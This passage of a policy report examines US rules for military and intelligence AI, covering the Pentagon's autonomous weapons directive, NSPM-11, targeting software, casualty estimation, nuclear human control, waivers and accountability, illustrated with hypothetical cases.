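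Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department did not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function.

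American policy does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people believe it does. The policy allows lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and "human judgment" means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control of it. A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may be true of past practice, but the directive does not require it, and sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without a human authorizing the strike.

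Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to search a 20-kilometre square for two hours and attack any enemy radar of a certain type. The commander has judged that the radars are lawful targets, studied what else is in the square and set the limits. Nobody approves the individual attacks. Under the directive, the drones must be able to keep to the limits on time and area, and must break off or ask for instructions if they cannot. The commander's judgment may no longer be good at the moment of attack if the area has changed since it was made. Very little may change in empty desert in two hours, but in a town a family could park beside the radar ten minutes into the search.

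### Tests, senior reviews and exemptions

Developers must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unplanned behaviour. They must also show that they can reprogram the software quickly, and retest it after changes. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive does not say what level is acceptable.

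Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they reach troops. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check whether the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The officials then require test results, trained operators, readable controls, a finished legal review and a plan for spotting changes that could make the weapon fail.

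A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This rule is sensible for AI because one software update can change what a weapon recognises. But the directive does not define a substantial difference, and a supplier that updates its model every few months will have a reason to call each change small.

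The table shows how the directive would treat five systems.

| System | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A homing missile fired at a tank the gunner has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A supervised gun that automatically shoots down missiles heading for a crewed ship | Autonomous, defending against equipment | No |
| A similar gun that automatically fires at people approaching a base | Autonomous | Yes |
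| A drone sent to find and attack any tank in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Headquarters software that ranks suspected fighters for air strikes | Not a weapon | Outside the directive |

The ship's gun is exempt from senior review because a person supervises it, its targets are objects, and an attack by many missiles at once would leave no time to approve each shot. The directive also exempts from this review supervised weapons that target equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal devices, such as jammers, used against equipment. It does not apply at all to cyber operations, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

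The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The general duties to test the weapon, review its legality and preserve human judgment still apply. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work, because the department has not publicly confirmed whether it has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October audit in which officials said that AI weapons projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department is not publicly known to use any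 of the advanced commercial models at the centre of that dispute inside an autonomous weapon.

### The overdue update

In NSPM-11, the White House gave Hegseth until about 3 September 2026 to update the directive and told the department to review it every year after that. The update had to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and had to fit the memorandum's four pillars. The White House did not tell Hegseth whether to keep the phrase about human judgment, the two senior reviews or the waiver.

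As of early December 2026, the department has not published an updated directive, though it may have finished one. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress could know more than the public does. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best available guide.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that a rushed update would weaken the tests. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked six questions:

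- How would the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from targets that AI software recommends?
- Had the department assessed whether adversaries might use autonomous weapons incidents to cost the United States its access to allied territory?
- How was it balancing speed against the danger that an enemy would manipulate a system into killing the wrong people?
- What protected civilians in countries that host American forces?
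- Had allies been told about autonomous weapons in their territory?
- Who was working on preventing and responding to civilian harm?

The questions about allies point to a military reason for caution. If an enemy tricked a hastily approved weapon into hitting a village near an American base, the host government might close the base, a far greater loss to the United States than one drone. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

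Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. His confidence is harder to share for faults that soldiers may never discover, such as misidentified targets.

Others want the update to tighten the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks. The formation is a "specific target group", so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. But if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive and the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose or selecting new targets themselves. The directive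 does not specify how tightly an operator must define a group, or how long the choice remains valid. A time limit, or a rule that the drones need new approval once a formation breaks up, would settle most such cases.

Congress might define human judgment instead. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democrats, would require one of two levels of human judgment for each weapon, depending on how dangerous its failure would be. The bill does not explain what people must do differently at the higher level.

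The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command could also affect who is responsible for the reviews. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to talk to Congress by the end of December about giving the command the power to buy equipment. No public plan changes who signs the senior approvals. But the directive makes the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing weapons, testing them and submitting them for review. A new command that bought its own weapons would not be on that list unless the update added it.

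### Why targeting software falls outside the directive

The directive applies only to weapons. A missile launcher whose own software highlights a tank for the gunner counts as a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive covers it. But if a program at headquarters recommends the same tank and a pilot bombs it, the directive covers at most the bomb, even though the program may have had more influence than the bomb's guidance on who died.

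Commanders who use such a program must still follow the law of war, their rules of engagement and the department's 2020 principles for AI. None of these requires three senior officials to examine the software before use. The 2024 Framework would often have required testing and oversight instead, because its rules for high-impact uses applied when a program's recommendation was a principal basis for a strike. Those rules ended with the Framework in June.

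The House version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to software that materially influences decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". He told the magazine that the matter is pressing because planners, who used to ask software how to attack a given target, now also ask it what to attack. He added that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI reached its plan.

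Applying the directive's procedure unchanged would probably be a mistake, because three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot review every map tool and search engine that a targeting staff uses. They could instead review only the few programs that nominate people or buildings for attack, and leave the rest to lower-level testing.

### Where approval can become a formality

In another invented case, an American task force is fighting a militia that fires rockets from a city. Software helps the task force with each step of an attack on a warehouse.

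1. **Detection.** The software searches satellite images and drone video and marks 300 possible rocket stores. The analyst sees what it marked and not what it missed, and meets the warehouse for the first time as a suspected target.
2. **Identification.** The software links the warehouse to a militia member's phone and to a database entry that lists it as a military store. The analyst confirms that the two records agree. If someone connected the phone to the militia because of the old entry, the agreement proves very little.
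3. **Ranking.** The software puts the warehouse fourth on a list of 60. The staff have time to examine 20 sites, so the ranking settles which people are in danger, although no one signs it.
4. **Choice of weapon.** The software recommends a bomb and predicts two civilian deaths. Officers debate whether two is acceptable and do not ask where the number came from.
5. **Approval.** A lawyer and the commander read a one-page summary. They can judge whether it would be lawful to bomb a rocket store if two civilians were likely to die. They cannot tell from the page whether the building is a rocket store.
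6. **Attack.** Hours later, a drone crew sees children's bicycles outside. The crew may be the last people able to stop the strike, but they know that everyone before them has approved it.

Having several people review a strike may add little protection if they all rely on the same information. Suppose a targeting system lists a building as a warehouse, but it has since become a school. If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the mistake, it would get past all of them only about 3% of the time. If all five relied on the same outdated entry, it could get past them every time. At least one reviewer should therefore have to find recent evidence from outside the system and look specifically for signs that the building is civilian.

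Officers also need time to judge each target. A targeting officer in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, let the officer sign off on up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. This cuts the time per target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds. The faster pace is harmless if the software has only taken over typing and map-reading, but dangerous if it leaves the officer less time to question whether a target should be approved.

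### Israeli systems in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza has produced more detailed testimony than any other case, but people strongly disagree about what the testimony proves. The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses AI to recommend targets. In November 2023 it described a system called the Gospel, which helps intelligence staff produce targets quickly, and said the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said such a system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year.

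The more serious allegations concern a different system, Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said that:

- Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants
- staff relied on it after a check of a sample found it right about 90% of the time
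- they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

If those figures were right and the sample was representative, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake, and one officer could have approved the whole list in 26 working days.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the 20-second figure.

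The two accounts are partly compatible. A database that cross-references records can work as a list of suspects if busy staff treat it as one, and staff may have lacked the time to verify each target even though written rules required it. But six officers' accounts cannot establish what an entire military did over many months. The software's logs, which Israel has not published, could settle much of the argument by showing how long each analyst spent on a target and which documents they opened. Other militaries should keep such logs even before they face allegations.

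### American operations

Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that AI image-recognition software had helped identify targets for air strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said that people checked the AI's work at every step. The command had also tried software that recommended the order of attack and the weapons to use, but found it worse than human planners.

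The Pentagon relied much more heavily on such tools in 2026. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the department used a lot of AI decision-support software to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS. The department has not published an account of what the model did, so its role could have been anything from proposing targets to formatting orders.

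Even at a thousand attacks in a day, or one every 86 seconds, people could have checked every target. Spending an hour on each would take about 42 people on duty around the clock, which the American military can easily manage, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war. The pace is more worrying for targets that software found after the fighting began.

Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that a record had labelled a military facility. The data were reportedly out of date. NOTUS reports that the use of AI came under scrutiny after the strike, but does not report that an AI system selected the school. An old record can mislead a human planner just as easily, but software that draws on such records can copy one outdated label into many plans before anyone checks the building.

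The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that the military complies with the law and that responsibility for using any AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is the right legal position, but an operator who receives only a label and a set of coordinates may be unable to tell if they are wrong.

### Estimating civilian casualties

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders therefore need an estimate of how many civilians an attack might kill. The 2024 Framework barred agencies from using AI to make this estimate, or to judge whether civilians were present, unless they tested the system rigorously for defined uses throughout its life and had it overseen by trained people who remained responsible for the result.

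Both conditions closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 principles, which the 2023 directive repeats and NSPM-11 did not rescind. Military staff who use AI to estimate casualties therefore still have a policy reason to test and supervise it. But the principles are broad aims, while the Framework's rule was a ban that allowed no waivers and also covered agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA.

A simple model from Gaza shows why the testing matters. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israeli officers often estimated the number of people in a building from phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood. Suppose 40 people normally live in a building and phone activity in the area has fallen by 75%. The model would predict that 10 people remain. But the model is most likely to fail in war, when it is used, because families may have no electricity to charge their phones or may have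 taken in relatives from elsewhere. There could be 40 people inside, or 60.

The newspaper also reported that an order at the start of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules after the attack of 7 October 2023 and said its methods were lawful. A fixed ceiling makes an automated estimate of civilian deaths more dangerous, because an officer under pressure may treat any number below the ceiling as permission to strike.

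An average can also leave out what a commander most needs to know. An estimate of two deaths could mean that two people are almost certainly in the building, or that there is a 95% chance it is empty and a 5% chance that 40 people are sheltering there. In the second case, it might be well worth waiting an hour for a drone to look. A useful system would therefore show the range of outcomes and the age of its data. Its developers would also compare its predictions with what investigators found after earlier strikes, though militaries often do not know how many civilians they killed.

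Even a perfect estimate of civilian harm would not determine whether an attack is lawful. The law has no formula for weighing civilian lives against a destroyed radar, so a person has to decide what is excessive and be able to explain why.

### Would these systems save lives?

The American government argued in a March 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated target identification, tracking and selection can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. In NSPM-11, the White House likewise expects AI to enable precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians".

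Human judgment has a poor enough record to make this plausible. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched an entry on the list of protected sites. Simple software could have found the match instantly. Faster systems can also save lives when missiles are already heading for a ship or a base.

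But better accuracy in each strike does not guarantee fewer deaths overall. If AI cuts the average number of civilians killed per strike from two to one but lets commanders carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. The extra strikes might shorten the war and save more lives than they take, or they might just hit less important targets. NOTUS quotes Gallego on a version of this worry, that taking people out of the decision makes it "easier for you to go to war".

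Delegation can also weaken legal judgment without anyone breaking a rule. The law requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify a target. After months of good results, verification may feel unnecessary, and staff who no longer build the case for striking a target will gradually lose the skill to spot a weak one.

No public data compare civilian harm in similar operations with and without AI, so neither side can prove its case. The arguments for AI are much stronger for some uses than for others. Shooting down a missile requires speed and endangers few civilians. A program that warns of a nearby hospital can only prevent or delay a strike. A program that nominates thousands of people for attack needs far better evidence, because its errors are deadly and hard to discover afterwards. Militaries could adopt the protective uses quickly while holding back on target nomination.

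Retired Air Force general Bill Bender, who supports congressional oversight, pointed out to Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictions can also outlast the problems that justified them. Yearly reviews based on published error rates would help prevent this, and would give officials a better reason to relax a limit than a supplier's assurances.

### Keeping a human in nuclear decisions

The 2024 Framework barred agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could still use AI in the nuclear system, for example to help analyse satellite data, provided that a person remained part of each critical action.

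The word "informing" was important because the more realistic danger is that software will shape what a president believes during a crisis. No government is likely to announce that software will decide when to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few, and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. If the warning had gone straight to the leadership, it would have reached them without Petrov's judgment.

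Since the Framework's rescission, three kinds of public commitment still support the rule, and each has gaps.

| Commitment | What it supports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The fiscal 2025 defence act | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | A statement of policy, with no penalty; this principle covers execution and not the information behind the decision |
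| The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for actions critical to both informing and executing the decision | A president can replace it at any time |
| Joint statements, including one by Biden and China's Xi Jinping in November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not legally binding |

The act is the firmest of the three, because a president cannot repeal a law. But Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise the principle, which does not forbid anyone to use AI. The 2022 review's wording is very close to the Framework's, but the review does not depend on the Framework. NSPM-11 does not mention the review and so did not clearly withdraw it.

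A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would turn part of the rule into a prohibition by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not include a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Under the draft, a president could therefore still make the final decision from a list of options that software had written.

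Even a strict legal ban would not guarantee careful thought. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, and after officers detect it and arrange a call, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide. If AI writes the warning, ranks the options and predicts the enemy's reply, the president could formally make every decision and still have no independent view of the facts. Language models are an unreliable basis for such advice, since those that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers when only the order of the options changed. The officers who brief the president need to see the original sensor readings as well as the software's summary, and they need clear authority to report, as Petrov did, that they do not believe the alarm.

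## Naming who is responsible: officials, waivers, inventories and complaints

Rules on testing and human review depend on someone being responsible for carrying them out. When a company builds a tool for a large department, one office tests it, another approves it and a third uses it. Each can easily assume that somebody else has checked for a particular fault. To prevent this, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* gave specific officials duties and required them to keep records.

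### Officials, boards and records

Each agency had one Chief AI Officer, who advised the agency head, kept the list of high-impact uses and set up controls to keep non-compliant systems out of service. The officer also had to remove barriers to responsible use and promote the benefits of AI inside the agency and in public. Combining these jobs makes some sense, because project managers tend to avoid an official who only refuses things. But when a popular tool does badly in its tests, the officer has to judge it while also being responsible for promoting AI.

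The AI governance board had to include senior officials for information technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy and civil liberties, procurement, budgets, law and the agency's main mission. A commentary in Just Security suggested that such bodies might at least make officials justify their decisions to one another. The Framework required the full board to meet as often as needed to check that AI was performing as intended, but set no minimum number of meetings.

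Privacy and civil liberties officers, and others with oversight duties, reported directly to the agency head or the principal deputy, so they could bypass the Chief AI Officer. At least once a year they had to report on their oversight of AI and publish as much of the report as secrecy allowed. Department heads had to give them enough information, training and money to do the work.

The yearly inventory described each high-impact use, its purpose and benefits, and how the agency was managing the risks. The president's national security adviser could see from the inventories, for instance, that three departments relied on the same face-matching product and only one had found a fault in it. The Framework did not explicitly require agencies to list AI that affected their own staff, so an agency might have left out a tool that rated job performance.

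Agencies also needed a process for reporting, investigating and correcting "misuse" of AI. That word better describes an officer using a tool for a forbidden purpose than a tool producing an error. The Framework mentioned keeping records of "AI incidents" and lessons learned, but only among tasks that agencies "should" consider giving to oversight officials. An agency that recorded only misuse could see the same false match three times without connecting the cases.

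Training had to cover operators, developers, supervisors, privacy officers, the officials who decide whether to deploy a system, and the people who read its output.

### Who could complain, and who had to be told

Employees who work with classified systems cannot take their concerns to the press, so internal channels matter more to them than to most workers. The Framework required agencies to let staff who used AI for military or intelligence purposes report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety. Oversight officials could keep these reports confidential unless they involved "significant misconduct", including violations of law. The drafters may have meant only to stop officials from concealing crimes, but an employee about to report an unlawful programme could read the exception as a warning that they might be named.

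Agencies also had to tell federal staff if AI had informed an adverse decision about, for example, their employment or access to classified information. If staff disputed the decision, the agency had to give them a timely human review where practicable. Agencies were supposed to consult the workforce about such tools and seek consent where appropriate.

Outsiders got much less. The engineer in the invented airport case could have complained about the agency's use of AI, anonymously if appropriate, but had no comparable right to learn that AI was involved. Even the complaints procedure was only a task that agencies "should" consider assigning. A traveller who does not know about the score would probably complain about the officer's manner or the wait, and the complaint might never reach anyone who could correct the match.

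Secrecy serves a purpose, because telling a terrorist that software has flagged them could help them avoid detection next time. The Department of Homeland Security's redress programme for travellers generally refuses to confirm whether someone is on a watchlist for similar reasons. The case for secrecy is much weaker once officers have held a person overnight, since that person already knows the government suspects them. The agency could then disclose that an automated match contributed to the detention without revealing the data behind it. If even that is too risky, a reviewer with a security clearance could check every AI-based detention, whether or not anyone complains.

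### One waiver from start to finish

Suppose an armed group has kidnapped two American aid workers. A military intelligence unit wants to use software that compares voices in intercepted calls with recordings of the group's members. The use is high-impact because the software would help classify people as threats, so the unit has to test it in realistic conditions first. Collecting enough recordings in the local dialect would take six weeks. Under the Framework, a waiver would have worked like this:

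1. **Grounds.** The unit has to show that the test would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. It relies on the second ground. The first would suit a different case, such as a bias check that required an agency to record innocent people's religion.
2. **Consultation.** The Chief AI Officer consults the privacy and civil liberties officer "or other relevant agency officials". The word "or" would let the officer consult only colleagues who like the tool, and none of them has a veto.
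3. **Written finding.** The officer explains the decision in writing, using a risk assessment of this system in this setting. A careful finding would note that nobody knows the error rate for this dialect, and would forbid a raid based on a voice match alone.
4. **Signature.** The officer has to grant the waiver personally and cannot delegate the decision.
5. **Notice.** The officer tells the agency's leaders immediately, and the department head and the national security adviser within three days, with the scope, reasons and evidence. None of them has to approve it, so the unit may already be using the software when they hear.
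6. **Changed conditions.** A month later the hostages are free, and the unit wants to use the software against arms smugglers. The officer has to reassess the waiver and can revoke it at any time.
7. **Expiry.** The waiver lasts a year at most, and the officer reviews all waivers annually. But the Framework did not limit renewals, so a waiver meant to avoid a six-week delay could become a permanent exemption.
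8. **Reporting.** The waiver goes into the inventory and into the privacy officer's annual report. The department publishes how many waivers it has granted and how many are active, but a reader of those totals would not know that this one involved untested voice matching.

This procedure makes it easy to establish who allowed the exception and why. It is less effective at stopping a bad exception, because the person who signs it is also responsible for removing barriers.

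### The Pentagon's barrier removal board

The Defense Department made exceptions much easier to get in January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which also ordered "any lawful use" contracts, set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy's list of possible "blockers" includes testing, certification and authorisations to operate, the security approvals software needs before it can run on a government network. It also tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth called the effort a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

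| | Waiver under the 2024 Framework | Barrier Removal Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer, in person | A board set up by the under secretary for research and engineering |
| What they can waive | Minimum practices for a specific AI system | "Non-statutory requirements" |
| Grounds | Three, listed in the text | None listed |
| Written finding | Required | Not mentioned |
| Time limit | One year, renewable | Not mentioned |
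| Public count | Yearly | Not mentioned |

The board may have adopted stricter procedures since January. While the Framework was in force, its power to waive "non-statutory requirements" probably covered only the department's own rules, because a defence secretary had no obvious authority to let subordinates set aside a president's. Many of the department's rules deserve to go. If the Army has already certified a program's security, the Navy may gain little by spending months certifying it again, and the strategy pushes the services to accept one another's approvals. But with no listed grounds for waivers, the board could waive a useful test as easily as a pointless form.

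The strategy assigns responsibility clearly, but mostly for speed. Each of its seven leading projects has a "single accountable leader" who demonstrates progress every month. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office must measure how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. A leader who is responsible for meeting a deadline has a good reason to ask the board to drop a test, and the strategy gives nobody an equally strong reason to keep it.

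That AI office used to report to the deputy defence secretary and now belongs to the under secretary who set up the board. Some analysts feared that the move would sideline it. Its acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, disagrees and thinks the office can now move much more quickly, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Both could be right, since the office may deliver tools faster but have less independence to object to them. A new committee of senior Pentagon officials, the "AI Futures Steering Committee", might provide some balance. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires it to formulate policy on matters including AI evaluation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

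### Do safeguards slow adoption?

In NSPM-11, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", but gives no figures for the delay. Evaluating models certainly causes some delay. If a supplier released a new model every 13 weeks and a full evaluation took ten, staff would have the newest version for only three weeks before the next one came out. The Pentagon's strategy calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, which a ten-week evaluation would make impossible.

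In ICD 505, the intelligence community's directive on AI, ODNI took the opposite view and told agencies to govern AI so as to "accelerate and increase its adoption". The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees how agencies handle classified information, likewise called for innovation with "clear, responsible guardrails" in a March notice to agencies that use AI with sensitive records (ISOO 2026). This view is plausible. If no rule covers whether analysts may put secret documents into a chatbot, an official asked for permission will probably refuse, since a leak could end their career and a delay will not. A rule that specifies which documents may go into which tool makes it safe for the official to agree.

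The timing of recent projects is evidence against the strongest version of the White House's complaint. While the Framework was formally in force, the CIA generated its first AI-written intelligence report, the NSA reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos, and the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million staff access to leading models. But outsiders do not know whether the agencies followed the minimum practices on these projects. GenAI.mil began with unclassified data, so the ordinary federal rules may have applied to it instead of the Framework.

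Both sides are probably right about different steps. Clear rules speed up routine uses, while the practices for high-impact uses cause delay by design. To judge whether a delay is worthwhile, an agency could record how long each check takes and what it finds. If 20 independent evaluations take three months each and none changes a decision, the agency should shorten them. If four reveal a fault that would have put innocent people on a watchlist, the delay seems worthwhile. The Pentagon's strategy requires metrics for speed and use but not a count of faults found.

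### What NSPM-11 leaves to commanders

NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" at every level of command. One advantage over the older system is that a commander can stop using a tool, add staff or change an order, whereas a Chief AI Officer may only be able to advise. Nguyen, in an assessment with Horowitz, approves of placing accountability with the people who already hold authority. Horowitz adds that such a system works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks.

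But in this passage, leaders must answer for duties concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and the law on civil liberties and privacy. Accuracy comes under the assurance pillar, whose duties fall on the "national security enterprise" as a whole. A commander whose lawful, unbiased tool made an error might therefore argue that the accountability pillar did not apply. The memorandum also provides no inventory, complaints route or right to notice. Its only detailed procedure for exceptions lets an agency keep a supplier whose contract it would otherwise have to end.

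The White House defined "AI incident response" in the memorandum but never used the phrase, perhaps because officials meant to use it in the governance policy, which is still not public. The definition covers data loss and "performance degradation", including malfunctions and attacks. A tool that makes no more false flags than its specification allows has not degraded, so its mistakes might not count as incidents. NSPM-11 does retain training, ordering a national security curriculum on what AI can and cannot do, due by about 3 October 2026.

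### The intelligence agencies' own rules

ICD 505 is much more specific. It requires each intelligence agency to:

- have a senior AI officer who oversees each system until the agency retires it
- set up procedures for reporting misuse, and accept anonymous complaints when appropriate
- audit its AI periodically and enter every model in a shared registry
- have a process for identifying who is accountable when a system produces unexpected or inaccurate results.

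Intelligence staff remain accountable for decisions they make with AI. They must also be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate, which the 2024 Framework did not state explicitly. The directive makes agency heads responsible for issuing waivers, which agencies must report to the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer within three days.

John Beieler, then the intelligence community's AI chief, said in 2024 that the coming rules should hold up no matter who was in charge, according to The Washington Times (2024). So far they have held up better than the Framework. After Trump returned to office, ODNI amended ICD 505 to reflect his orders against diversity programmes but left the directive in place. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it in July 2026, though that copy is on an archive site and is weak evidence that agencies still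 follow the directive. The policy updates that NSPM-11 ordered may soon change it again.

Some duties are now set by statute, which a president cannot rescind by memorandum. In December 2025, Congress required every intelligence agency to have a Chief AI Officer and told agency heads to track their AI's safety, fairness and lawfulness, among other qualities (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*, 2025). Another part of the same act requires training on analytic standards to cover how to report bias or a lack of objectivity, which could give analysts a way to challenge a slanted AI draft (U.S. Congress, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025).

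The weak point is the post of community-wide Chief AI Officer, on which the waiver reports and the model registry both depend. Agencies may also have to send the officer reports of misuse. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone was doing the job. Section 6602 assigns work to the post, but the post does not exist in law. A House bill would create it. If the post is empty, an agency's waiver report might go unread even if it is sent on time.

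The community's 2020 ethics documents assign fewer duties to specific people. ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* calls for human judgment, especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. According to ODNI, a companion ethics framework guides staff who buy, build or use AI. In July 2026, a month after Trump rescinded the 2024 Framework, the community's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed it alongside the 2020 documents. An employee who read the page could reasonably have believed that the old rules still applied.

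### Tracing one wrong flag

Suppose an intelligence agency uses software to score its employees for signs that they might leak secrets. Managers move a linguist to a night shift to cover a crisis in Asia, and the linguist begins opening hundreds of files at three in the morning. The software has no data on shifts and gives the linguist a score of 91 out of 100. A security officer suspends the linguist's access to classified information the same day. Two months later, the agency dismisses the linguist because the job requires that access.

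| Person | What went wrong | Where an investigator would look |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the software on day workers and disclosed this only in an appendix | The data description supplied with the product |
| Tester | Included 40 night workers among 5,000 employees and reported only the average error rate | The raw test results |
| Approving official | Signed without asking how staff would notice a false flag | The impact assessment |
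| Operator | Did not telephone the linguist's manager | The log of what the operator opened |
| Agency head, in the commander's role | Ordered same-day suspension for every score above 90 | The order |

The agency head and the approving official should answer for most of this. The order left the operator little room to check, and blaming the operator alone would repeat the "moral crumple zone" problem. The tester deserves criticism for hiding a weak result in an average. The developer's share is smaller because it disclosed the gap, but it would be much larger if the appendix had claimed that the software worked for everyone. Several people each make a modest mistake, and no single mistake seems serious enough to explain the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980.

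Records make it possible to divide responsibility, but the October audit of the Pentagon's AI weapons projects suggests that staff cannot always be relied on to keep them.

The linguist most urgently needs the job back, and that should not have to wait until investigators agree on who was at fault. Under the Framework, the agency would have had to disclose that AI had informed the decision and, where practicable, offer a human review. A 1995 executive order still gives people who lose a clearance a written explanation and an appeal, as far as national security allows, but it does not require the agency to mention AI. Without knowing that AI was involved, the linguist might spend the appeal denying disloyalty and never think to mention the night shift.

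### The responsibility gap

Suppose everyone had done their job. The developer used good data, the tester included night workers, the officials set sensible limits, and the operator called the manager, who was also misled. The software still flagged the linguist because of a combination of habits that nobody could have expected to matter.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally to blame for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. A machine that learns its own rules from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee, so it would be unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets, and concluded that using them would be wrong because a just war requires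 that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

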